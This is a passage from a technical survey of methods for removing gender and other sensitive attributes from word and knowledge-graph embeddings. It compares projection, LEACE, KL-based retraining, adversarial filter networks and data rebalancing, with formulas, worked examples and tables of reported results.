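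Equalizing can erase real differences in meaning, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" (to grandfather a regulation), which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a soft version, which applies one linear transformation to the whole vocabulary. The transformation is optimized to preserve the dot products between words while shrinking the gender components of neutral words, and a weight λ sets the balance between these goals.

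Before debiasing, most crowd workers judged 19% of word2vec's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped. Hard debiasing reduced this to 6% and changed scores on three standard tests of word meaning by at most 0.4 points. The soft version, with λ = 0.2, removed less of the bias.

### Editing professions instead of people

Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a master's thesis supervised by Evaggelia Pitoura, adapted projection to knowledge graphs. A graph has its own entities for "male" and "female", so Bourli used the difference between their vectors instead of combining word pairs. If o is a profession's vector and d̂ is the attribute direction scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

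o′ = o − λ (o·d̂) d̂

At λ = 1 the profession's embedding loses its whole component along the attribute direction, and at λ = 0.5 it loses half. Bourli edited the embeddings of professions rather than people so that the model could still answer questions about a person's gender. The paired update makes this impossible once it closes the attribute gap.

The table gives the results for TransE. Each component is an average over the professions associated with one of the two values. For gender, accuracy is the share of correct answers in the top ten, measured on the 40 most biased professions in a Wikidata sample. For the other attributes, it is the share in the top five, measured on the 20 most biased professions in a Freebase sample.

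| Attribute values | Components, λ = 0 | Components, λ = 0.5 | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 0.5 | Accuracy, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, female | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Catholicism, Judaism | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| US, UK | 0.18, 0.13 | 0.09, 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| African American, German | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

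At λ = 1 every component is zero. Bourli calls the loss of accuracy small. It was measured on the professions that the method changes most, so the average loss over all professions is probably smaller. With TransH, a relative of TransE that projects entities onto a separate plane for each relation, accuracy fell by one or two points for every attribute except ethnicity, where it fell by seven.

The fall in the components is weak evidence of success, because the formula guarantees that they fall. The components also differ little between neutral and biased professions, averaging 0.06 for professions that were neutral in the Wikidata data and 0.07 for male ones.

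Predictions are a better test. Bourli used the models to predict the ten people most likely to hold each profession. After debiasing, the favored group reached its expected share of the ten in fewer professions. But when Bourli grouped the professions into clusters, many clusters were still lopsided at λ = 0.8.

Some bias can also remain in the predictions, for a reason the thesis doesn't discuss. Bourli's TransE scores triples by distance. With the straight-line distance and λ = 1, the person's own gender component still adds the same amount to the distance from every profession. This cannot affect which profession ranks first for that person, but it can affect which person ranks first for a profession, which is the ranking Bourli tested.

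### The paired update as a projection

With the dot-product version of TransE, the paired update that closes the attribute gap is itself a projection. Write d for the attribute direction, e_a − e_b. The update adds α*d to the person's vector, where α* = −m / ‖d‖² and the gap m is (e_j + r_g)·d. Substituting these gives

e_j′ = e_j − [(e_j·d) / ‖d‖²] d − [(r_g·d) / ‖d‖²] d

Without the last term, this is the neutralizing formula, written for a direction of any length. The last term, which is the same for everyone, moves the result from the plane through the origin to a parallel plane where "male" and "female" score equally. Because d is perpendicular to that plane, the paired update is an orthogonal projection onto it, so it moves each person's embedding the shortest distance that makes the two scores equal.

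In the earlier example, "male" is at (1, 0), "female" is at (−1, 0) and a person is at (0.6, 0.5). If the gender relation is (0.2, 0) instead of zero, ordinary projection moves the person to (0, 0.5) and leaves a gap of 0.4 in favor of "male". The paired update moves the person to (−0.2, 0.5), which makes the gap zero.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) derives a similar result for probes. It trains a probe to predict the attribute, then changes each embedding to reduce the loss

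L = ½ (log p − log(1 − p))²

where p is the probability the probe gives to one attribute value. With a step size of 1 / ‖∇f‖², where ∇f is the gradient of the probe's output, the result is a projection. If p comes from a softmax over "male" and "female", the expression in brackets is the attribute gap, and the step is exactly the paired update with α*. The method uses neural-network probes, whose gradients differ from one embedding to another, so it repeats the process.

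One of the three remaining differences between the methods is where they stop. Ordinary projection stops at the plane through the origin, while the paired update can stop before, at or beyond the tie. Kim and colleagues' retrieval models went beyond it and favored documents about women. Bourli's λ also lets projection stop short of the plane or go past it, since 0.5 is half the full step and a value above 1 would reverse the association.

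Another choice is whether to edit the vectors for people or those for professions. This has a limited effect on the dot-product score, because removing a direction d from either vector also removes its contribution to their product. Either way, a man and a woman who differ only along d will score equally for "banker" and for "baritone". The two methods can still rank the professions differently, but the difference is the same for everyone.

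Editing people and editing professions differ more in their side effects. Editing people also changes their scores for languages, places and family relations, while editing professions doesn't. But if only the professions are edited, people's vectors still contain gender information, and any other system that uses those vectors can learn from it. Editing professions is therefore safer when only profession prediction matters, and editing people is better when someone else will reuse their embeddings.

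Bourli and the paired update find the gender direction from the vectors for "male" and "female", while hard debiasing uses ten word pairs. Either direction may miss some differences in how the embedding represents men and women.

### Gender that survives the projection

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remained in Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard-debiased vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, excluding words on the lists of gendered terms, and clustered them into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original male–female split for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

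They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on another 4,000. It correctly predicted the original gender of 88.9% of those, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, a method that tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training, the figure was 96.5%.

Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the similarities between most words, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the number of male words near it was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 afterward. Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a way to measure bias but does not determine it. A résumé classifier that never sees "he" or "she" could still learn to favor words associated with one gender over words associated with the other.

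The cluster and classifier results somewhat overstate the problem. The most female words in the test included "mums" and "breastfeeding", whose connection with women is not a stereotype, and strongly gendered words are the easiest to classify. The results for professions don't have this weakness, and they matter most here.

Removing gender from only some of the vectors can increase bias in a system that uses them. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained classifiers to identify people's occupations from about 397,000 online biographies. For each of 28 occupations, they calculated the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly, then averaged these differences to measure bias. They also trained a probe to predict gender from each classifier's internal representation.

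| Word vectors | Accuracy | Gap between men and women | Probe accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Hard debiasing applied to every word | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Standard hard debiasing widened the gap by about 30%. Prost and colleagues' explanation is that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components act as noise that obscures the signal from words like "he" and "she". Hard debiasing removes only this noise, which makes the signal clearer. Applying the method to every word also removes the signal, because "he" and "she" then get the same vector.

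Prost and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.080 by equalizing the pairs alone. When they projected every word without equalizing the pairs, the gap was 0.103, still worse than with the original vectors. A fall in an embedding's own bias score is therefore not enough to show that a system using the embedding will be fairer.

### Removing all the linear information

If one direction is not enough, an obvious reply is to remove more of them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from data:

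1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
2. Project the embeddings so that this classifier's output no longer depends on them.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

The learned directions worked better than hand-picked ones. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten learned directions from GloVe, a linear classifier identified a word's original gender bias with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after they removed the differences between ten chosen word pairs.

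INLP is designed to prevent any linear probe from predicting the attribute better than by guessing, a property called linear guarding. After 35 rounds on GloVe, a linear probe's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Much of the bias among neighboring words remained, and the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Projection can reduce accuracy considerably. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP with 300 linear classifiers to BERT embeddings of biographies, then used the embeddings to classify occupations. The gap between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In an experiment with tweets, they correlated race with sentiment by taking 80% of the positive tweets from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other. INLP cut the gap between the groups from 0.45 to 0.15, but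 accuracy dropped from 84% to 67%.

Removing an attribute may not require many rounds of projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed words' nearest neighbors less, although INLP did better on one test of bias.

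*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear guarding holds if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, so its average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector. If those vectors are equal, the probe's average output is the same for every group, and under any of the usual (convex) training losses the probe does no better than a constant guess.

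The theorem shows that the paired update can miss some gender information. Suppose the average embedding is (0.5, 0.3) for men and (−0.5, 0.1) for women, and the attribute direction is the first coordinate. The update gives everyone the same first coordinate, but the averages still differ by 0.2 in the second, so a linear probe can detect gender there.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For two groups, its formula reduces to

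x′ = x − c [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Here c is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. As in the paired update, every embedding moves along the same line. But this line comes from the average embeddings of actual men and women instead of the vectors for "male" and "female", and the distance each embedding moves accounts for correlations between coordinates.

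For example, suppose the groups' averages differ only in the first coordinate, and both coordinates have an overall average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Orthogonal projection moves a person at (0.6, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). LEACE moves the person to (0.25, 0.5), because 0.25 is the linear prediction of the first coordinate from the second. Both methods make the groups' averages equal, but the average squared change across everyone is 0.75 with LEACE and 1 with orthogonal projection.

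On BERT embeddings of biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when *LEACE* refitted the occupation classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158. About two-thirds of the improvement disappeared, even though the embeddings had not changed. A new model trained on debiased embeddings therefore needs its own bias measurement.

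### Splitting embeddings into attributes

Projection assumes that an attribute adds roughly the same vector to everyone who has it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *EXTRACT* on embeddings of 6,040 MovieLens users, which a knowledge-graph model had learned from film ratings alone. They divided the users into 14 groups by gender and age, averaged the embeddings in each group, and tried to write each average as a gender vector plus an age vector.

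The sums had an average cosine similarity of 99.8% with the real averages, compared with at most 99.0% when Guo and colleagues shuffled the group labels. In a more demanding test, the sums identified their own groups 79% of the time, compared with at most 14% for shuffled labels. Adding occupation, which made 241 groups, reduced the figure to 23%, compared with at most 8% for shuffled labels. Gender and age therefore combine almost additively in group averages, but the test doesn't show that an individual's embedding is a sum of demographic parts.

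Guo and colleagues then removed gender by repeatedly projecting the user embeddings. After ten rounds, a gender probe's accuracy had fallen from 73% to 54%, where 50% is guessing. The typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 1.26 for untrained random embeddings. Age was harder to remove. An age probe's accuracy fell from 72% to 62%, and the rating error rose to 1.01, about a third of the way from the original model to random embeddings.

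For attributes with many values, one method shifts each group's embeddings so that all the groups have the same average. By LEACE's theorem, this guards against linear probes. In a test on a graph of research papers, with the conference as the sensitive attribute, a probe's accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, but the share of correct answers in the model's top ten also fell, from 0.29 to 0.21. The method requires a group label for every item it edits, unlike LEACE and the paired update, which don't need labels once the direction has been calculated.

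### Gender within a profession

Linear guarding applies to a population as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender could be unpredictable across a dataset yet predictable among the nurses in it, and they trained each INLP classifier on a single profession to reduce the problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attribute is associated with a model's prediction target, embeddings can't be linearly guarded both overall and within each class while keeping any linear information about the target.

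An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 40% of men and 10% of women are bankers, and a linear score is 1 for every banker and 0 for everyone else. The average score is 0.4 for men and 0.1 for women, so the score reveals something about gender. Linear guarding requires equal averages. Adding 0.3 to every woman's score would equalize them, but then female bankers would score 1.3 and male bankers 1, so a banker's score would reveal their gender. The only way to avoid a gender gap both overall and among bankers is to stop distinguishing bankers from everyone else.

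He and colleagues tested LEACE on image embeddings from several models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes and a set of 19,237 chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They measured how much better than chance a probe could predict the attribute within each class. For the facial attributes, probes still did better than chance after LEACE on all four models tested.

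Ordinary tests can miss traces of the attribute that remain after projection. A linear probe always performs at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so that result is not evidence that the attribute has been removed from new data. In the X-rays, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe of the edited embeddings did worse at detecting tubes overall than predicting them from the diagnosis alone, a result that could be mistaken for complete protection.

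TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes the differences between groups within each class but keeps the differences between classes. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage. For professions, the aim would be to make male and female bankers indistinguishable, though the model could still predict "banker" more often for men. That suits someone who objects only to treating equally qualified people differently, but someone who wants men and women to receive the same predictions overall would still need ordinary LEACE.

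*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced nonlinear probes to near-random accuracy on some tasks, including gender in GloVe, with a projection that matches the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. Gender became harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions, but this also left less room for other information.

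*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) replaces projection with a trained encoder and decoder. The encoder produces a new embedding, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the original from that embedding and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the new embedding doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any remaining statistical dependence between the two. On biographies, the method preserved more information about professions for a given level of gender leakage than the other methods tested.

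Simai and colleagues prove that no probe of any kind can recover the attribute if reconstruction is perfect and the new embedding is fully independent of it. Training on real data may not achieve either condition. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping in the embedding, which is untrue of a graph in which 96% of bankers are men. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did only a little damage, but the association between gender and banking in Wikidata is large.

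## Removing the attribute by retraining

Projection and the paired update edit an embedding after training. If they change only the vectors for people, the vectors for professions still reflect the original, gendered data. Retraining lets both sets of vectors adapt to each other, but it takes longer, and each change of settings requires another full training run.

The retraining method closest to the paired update comes from the same group. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues added a loss term that pushes each person's scores for gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality towards an even distribution. They kept the triples for these attributes in the training data because the term depends on what the model learns from them.

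### An even distribution as the target

For each person in a batch of training triples, the model scores the common values of each sensitive attribute: the two most common genders, and the 30 most common religions, ethnicities and nationalities. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The new term is the KL divergence between a target distribution and these probabilities:

L_KL = Σ G_v ln(G_v / P_v)

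Here P_v is the probability the model gives to value v, and G_v is its target, which is ½ for each of two genders or 1/30 for each of 30 religions. Averaged over people and attributes, the term joins the ordinary loss, L_CE, which rewards the model for scoring true triples above false ones:

L = L_CE + w L_KL

The weight w sets how much debiasing counts.

The KL term changes only the vectors for people, while the ordinary loss keeps training the vectors for "male", "female" and the gender relation to predict gender as well as possible. The ordinary loss therefore fits a direction that separates men from women, and the KL term moves the vectors for people until that direction no longer separates them. This is a form of adversarial training that uses the model's own score function to detect the attribute, whereas other adversarial methods usually need a separate network.

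The target can also be uneven. For example, Fisher and colleagues suggest that a user who mainly wants to hide whether someone is a believer could group the religions and set the target accordingly.

### The same line as the paired update

The connection with the paired update follows from the formulas, although Fisher and colleagues did not spell it out. Under a softmax, the derivative of L_KL with respect to the score of value v is P_v − G_v. In the dot-product version of TransE, that score is (e_j + r_g)·e_v, so its gradient with respect to the person's vector is e_v. Multiplying the two and adding over all values gives

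∂L_KL/∂e_j = Σ (P_v − G_v) e_v

With two genders, P_b = 1 − P_a, so P_b − ½ is the negative of P_a − ½. The sum becomes

∂L_KL/∂e_j = (P_a − ½)(e_a − e_b)

This is the attribute direction multiplied by a number. Training subtracts the gradient, so one plain gradient step with learning rate η is a paired update with

α = −η w (P_a − ½)

The gap between the two scores now determines the sign and size of the step. A man whose "male" score is higher moves towards "female", a woman whose "female" score is higher moves towards "male", and the step is zero when the scores tie. In the worked example, a gap of 1.2 gives P_a = 0.77. If ηw is 0.1, the first α is −0.027, less than a tenth of the −0.3 that would close the gap at once. The steps get smaller as the gap narrows.

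When an attribute has more than two values, the KL term pushes a person's embedding away from every value whose probability is above its target and towards every value whose probability is below it. In the earlier example, comparing nationality A with the average of B and C left C with the highest score. The KL term would keep moving the embedding until all three scores were equal.

In practice, the vectors for "male" and "female" keep changing during retraining, so the attribute direction changes too, whereas the paired update uses the direction in a finished embedding. The ordinary loss also works against the KL term. Each time the model trains on (person1, gender, male), this loss pulls person1 back towards "male", so the person's vector may settle before "male" and "female" tie. A larger w brings it closer to the tie.

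### Adding the attribute back where it is allowed

The KL term on its own has the same fault as the paired update: it takes gender away from "baritone" as well as "banker". Fisher and colleagues dealt with this by learning an attribute vector for each value, such as "female" or "Catholic". When the model scores a permitted triple, it adds the vector for the person's recorded value:

score = (e_j + v_a + r)·t

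Here v_a is the attribute vector, r the relation and t the tail. For any other triple, the model uses e_j alone.

To train each attribute vector to represent its attribute, the method copies each sensitive triple and gives the copy a twin relation. For example, a Catholic's religion triple appears once with the person's plain vector and once, under the twin relation, with the "Catholic" vector added. The method discards the twin relations after training because they only predict attributes that the model has already been given.

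Someone has to decide what is permitted, so Fisher and colleagues listed 60 relations for Freebase and 88 for Wikidata. They made a finer list for professions, permitting 128 in Freebase and 1,411 in Wikidata. The table gives examples.

| Attribute | Freebase relation | Wikidata relation | Freebase profession | Wikidata profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Opera singer's voice type | Spouse | Crown princess | Queen |
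| Religion | Religion founded | Place of burial | Rabbi | Chaplain |
| Ethnicity | Languages | Mother | Holy Roman Emperor | None |
| Nationality | Place of birth | Member of political party | Samurai | US Attorney General |

They labeled the Freebase professions by hand. Wikidata has about 12,000 professions, so they used rules. A profession may use religion if its description contains "religious", "religion" or "divine", if it is a subclass of an entity such as "cleric" or "saint", or if its entry has a religion property. They then removed the false positives by hand; there were fewer than five.

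They do not present the lists as correct or complete, and some entries are debatable. For instance, letting gender influence the prediction of a spouse allows the model's predictions to rest on the assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman.

Attribute vectors also help only people whose attribute is recorded. In *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data*, Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) found that over 97% of the people in Wikidata had no recorded religion, so a vector for "Catholic" would rarely be used.

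During retraining, the model learns the attribute vectors and the professions' vectors together, so it can adjust the scores to each other. No choice of α could do this, and after a paired update, scoring "baritone" with the man's original vector ranked it too high.

### Accuracy and speed

Fisher and colleagues trained TransE on FB15K, FB3M and a Wikidata sample of 283 million triples. They removed triples about the sensitive attributes, roughly 2% of the total, from the test data because the method is designed not to predict them. The first three columns show MRR, and the last shows training time on an eight-core desktop computer.

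| Model | FB15K | FB3M | Wikidata | Seconds per epoch, FB15K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TransE | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.493 | 68.4 |
| With KL term | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.485 | 71.0 |
| With KL term and attribute vectors | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.495 | 89.4 |
| Filter networks (Bose and Hamilton) | 0.426 | – | – | 533.3 |

The KL term made each epoch (one pass through the training data) take about 4% longer. The attribute vectors brought the total increase to 31%, mostly because the program has to look up which vector to add to which person.

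Attribute vectors recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on FB15K. Their effect is clearer on the permitted relations alone, where they raised the median relation's MRR by about 25% on FB15K, 6% on FB3M and 12% on Wikidata. Those gains are relative to the model with only the KL term, so they don't show whether the permitted relations did as well as in ordinary TransE.

The overall MRR may understate how much debiasing worsens predictions about professions, because it averages over every kind of test triple, including those about films and places, which the KL term does not directly affect.

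### What a probe can still find

To choose the weight w, Fisher and colleagues trained a separate model for each setting they tried. On FB15K, a weight of 1 was enough for gender, but religion, ethnicity and nationality needed 100. Even then, the scores for those three did not become equal, because balancing 30 values is much harder than balancing two.

The table shows how accurately a probe trained on the finished embeddings predicts gender. It also shows the average score gap, which is the score for a person's true gender minus the score for the other one.

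| Dataset | Weight for gender | Score gap, before and after | Probe, before and after | Always guessing "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | 1 | 2.79, 0.19 | 99.0%, 76.7% | 76.7% |
| FB3M | 1 | 2.25, 0.44 | 99.0%, 97.9% | 77.8% |
| FB3M | 100 | 2.25, 0.01 | 99.0%, 78.8% | 77.8% |
| Wikidata | 1 | 2.06, 0.49 | 99.8%, 97.9% | 77.7% |

On FB15K the probe did no better than guessing, whereas deleting the gender triples had left it at 85.3%. On FB3M, the weight chosen for FB15K removed four-fifths of the score gap but hardly affected the probe. A small but consistent gap is enough for a classifier, which can magnify it. Anyone who stops a paired update before the two scores are equal should expect the same result.

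Raising the weight to 100 brought the FB3M probe's performance close to chance and lowered MRR from 0.693 to 0.684, the same as ordinary TransE. Fisher and colleagues did not repeat the Wikidata run with a higher weight because one run took about ten hours on a system with 64 processors. The Wikidata MRR of 0.495 therefore comes from an embedding that still reveals gender almost perfectly, so it is not evidence that accuracy would hold up if gender were removed.

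Other attributes were harder to remove. With the higher weights on FB3M, the probe still predicted ethnicity correctly for 43% of people, compared with 23% for always guessing the most common ethnicity.

Fisher and colleagues also warn of a limit that a higher weight might not fix. The KL term is computed from the score function, so it pushes training to remove only what that function can detect. The dot-product version of TransE detects gender along a single direction. The embeddings of men and women could still differ in other directions, as they can after projection, and a neural network that takes them as input could use those differences. Fisher and colleagues advise testing with a probe at least as powerful as any model that will use the embeddings.

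The results for FB15K and for FB3M at the higher weight suggest that little gender information was hidden in this way. But accuracy is a coarse measure when 77% of people are men. If a probe could pick out a group in which only 60% were men, its best prediction for everyone in the group would still be "male". Its accuracy would not rise above the baseline, even though it had detected some gender information.

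### Filter networks

Fisher and colleagues wanted to improve on the method in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019). Bose and Hamilton wanted one model that could ignore any combination of attributes a user chose. In their example, a user presses a button marked "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". Another user might want the system to ignore age, or both age and gender.

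They gave each sensitive attribute k its own filter, a small neural network f_k that takes a vector and returns a new one of the same length. If a user selects a set S of attributes, the model averages the outputs of the matching filters:

e_j′ = (1/|S|) Σ f_k(e_j)

For each attribute, a second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the attribute from the filtered embedding. Training adjusts the embedding and the filters to keep the main model's predictions accurate while making the discriminators fail. The discriminators get five training steps for each step of the main model. The set S is chosen at random for every step, so the filters learn to work in combination.

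On MovieLens, this removed most of the gender information a new classifier could find. The classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.712 to 0.511. The typical error in predicted ratings rose 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01, although Bose and Hamilton describe the loss in performance on MovieLens and a Reddit dataset as roughly 10%. The average difference between the ratings predicted for men and women also fell sharply.

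On the Reddit data, the sensitive attributes were whether a user had commented in each of ten communities. When Bose and Hamilton held 10% of the combinations of these attributes out of training, the filters removed information about them almost as well as for the rest.

Debiasing failed on FB15K-237, where the "sensitive" attributes were common entity labels such as "award nominee". A classifier could still detect these labels with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.81, down from 0.97 to 0.99, and the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. The labels are strongly related to which facts are true of an entity, so hiding them is harder than hiding gender in a film recommender. It is also closer to hiding gender in a graph where 96% of bankers are men.

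Fisher and colleagues ran the published code on FB15K with real sensitive attributes. MRR was low, training took eight times as long, and the filters left a good deal of sensitive information in the embeddings. A probe predicted gender with 93.3% accuracy after the gender filter alone and 93.4% after all four filters. With all four, the score gap for gender was 6.85, more than twice that of ordinary TransE.

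They attribute this to the averaging. The filters for religion, ethnicity and nationality aren't trained to remove gender, so the three-quarters of the average that comes from them can still contain gender information. This fits the FB15K results but not the MovieLens results, where combining filters removed slightly more gender information than the gender filter did alone. Fisher and colleagues also set the weight of the adversarial penalty to 10 to protect accuracy, while Bose and Hamilton's default was 1,000. The comparison therefore probably understates how much the filters can remove, though a heavier penalty would likely reduce the MRR further.

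Arduini and colleagues apply the filter after training. Their Filtering Adversarial Network (FAN) takes a finished embedding h and trains a filter F against a gender discriminator, with a second loss, λ‖F(h) − h‖², that keeps each vector close to its original. Because it starts from finished embeddings, FAN needs neither the triples nor the original training program, and it works with any kind of embedding. In that respect it resembles fine-tuning more than retraining.

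They tested it on a cleaned DBpedia sample of people from the United States, with 44 occupations. The ranges cover two lengths of embedding training and two values of λ.

| Embedding | Gender accuracy, before and after | Occupation accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TransH | 0.67, 0.44–0.54 | 0.49, 0.48–0.49 |
| TransD | 0.68, 0.50–0.51 | 0.49, 0.41–0.44 |

The filter did not hurt occupation prediction with TransH, but TransD lost between a tenth and a sixth of its accuracy. Arduini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the filter does not hurt occupation prediction. Their original embeddings also revealed much less about gender than those of Fisher and colleagues, so there was less to remove. They presented the work as unfinished and measured occupation with a separate classifier instead of link prediction.

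A simple edit sometimes works better than retraining. On MovieLens, Guo and colleagues tried a training penalty on the distance between the average vectors of men and women. At the strongest penalty, a probe predicted gender with 58% accuracy and the rating error was 0.96. With repeated projection, both figures were lower, at 54% and 0.93. In their graph of research papers, retraining to hide the conference reduced a probe's accuracy to 14% and the share of correct answers in the top ten to 0.15, while shifting the finished embeddings gave 10% and 0.21.

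*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applied adversarial training to several text embeddings. Predicted candidate scores became more balanced between men and women for every embedding. Prediction error also fell for most of them, but the paper cautions that it measured error against scores that were themselves biased by gender. Link prediction tests have a similar weakness, because the test triples come from the same skewed graph as the training triples.

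### Balancing the people in the graph

Radstok and colleagues argue that the problem is in the data and that experts should correct it there. They point out that a debiased model is neutral only with respect to the tool that measured its bias, and that a stronger tool might find more bias. Fisher and colleagues gave the same warning about the score function.

They first tried SMOTE, a standard technique that creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, but it did not produce balanced predictions. They attribute this to the new "female" vectors falling in the same cluster as the existing ones they were made from, which makes the parts of the space that were already female even more so.

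They then added records of real women to Wikidata12k, a small Wikidata sample. For each of the sample's five most common occupations, they took women from the full graph whose records used the same relations and values as the sample. This raised the number of women from 717 to 3,610. They retrained the models and used them to predict the 100 people most likely to hold each occupation. The table shows the percentage of women in each group of 100.

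| Occupation | Original data | TransE, original | Balanced data | TransE, balanced | DistMult, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer | 1 | 2 | 50 | 92 | 50 |
| Politician | 13 | 20 | 34 | 47 | 49 |
| Writer | 25 | 25 | 35 | 75 | 61 |
| Actor | 57 | 62 | 57 | 67 | 63 |
| Physicist | 2 | 2 | 27 | 44 | 58 |

The predictions moved with the data but often went much too far. Radstok and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the predictions more variable, and interpret the surplus of women as a sign that the model is less biased than its data. That interpretation is hard to accept for footballers. If women make up half the footballers in the data but about nine in ten of TransE's top 100, the model is now biased toward women.

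Part of the overshoot may come from looking only at the top of the ranking. The balanced data contain about 2,900 footballers, split almost evenly between women and men. If their scores were normally distributed, women would need an average score only half a standard deviation above men's to make up three-quarters of the top 100.

The number of real women available also limits the method. Radstok and colleagues found only 31 female sports managers in DBpedia to balance 188 men, so women remained 14% of that occupation. They conclude that balancing improves the models' predictions overall, but they report only the gender split, not a measure of accuracy such as MRR.

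### Flipping a gender and deleting facts

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, asked what would happen to a person's predicted profession if the graph recorded the opposite gender and the model were trained again from the start. Doing this for every person would be far too slow, so they used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the training data would alter a trained model. For TransE with squared distance, their estimate reduces to

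B ≈ −[4 / (c_j N)] (e_j + r_p − e_p)·(e_a − e_b)

Here r_p and e_p are the vectors for the profession relation and the profession, N is the number of triples in the graph, and c_j grows with the number of facts about person j. A positive B means the profession would be easier to predict if the person were male.

Apart from the fraction in front, c_j, this is what the paired update measures in the same model. That factor reflects how retraining works. A person with hundreds of recorded facts has a vector fitted to all of them, so changing one fact barely moves it. The paired update moves the vectors of a famous physicist and an obscure one by the same amount. Du and colleagues found many people with many recorded facts who had a clear bias under the paired update and almost none under their own measure.

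Averaged over men and women separately, the gender-flip measure had a correlation of 0.61 with the gender balance of occupations in US census data, and the paired update had 0.59. A simpler measure, the average prediction error for women in an occupation minus the average for men, had a higher correlation of 0.67.

Flipping the gender triple also leaves the person's other facts unchanged, including those that correlate with gender. The measure therefore captures the direct effect of the recorded gender but misses the effect that remains when the gender triples are deleted.

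Du and colleagues used the simpler measure to test two ways of changing the data, which they offered as illustrations, not as the best available methods. One was to add fictional people of the rarer gender, each with only a gender and an occupation, until the gap between the numbers of men and women was halved. Fisher and colleagues had wanted to avoid this kind of invention. After retraining, the bias fell by 90% for physicists and 41% for architects, but by only 15% for actors and 7% for nurses, so the number of men and women in an occupation is evidently only one source of the bias.

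The other was to delete the triples that contributed most to an occupation's bias, up to 5,000 of them. This reduced bias much more than deleting triples at random, and the estimated effects had correlations above 0.95 with the effects measured after retraining.

The deleted facts were probably worth keeping. The most influential triples mostly stated that a particular person held the occupation, so reducing the male bias of "mathematician" largely means deleting the facts that certain men were mathematicians. People with many links had little influence, which suggests that the deletions mainly affect people about whom the graph contains few other facts. Du and colleagues did not report link-prediction accuracy afterwards, and each deletion targeted a single occupation.

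*Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) argues that debiasing during training has to be redesigned for each model. Its method, FairLink, automates the choice of what to change by learning an altered graph that different models can use.

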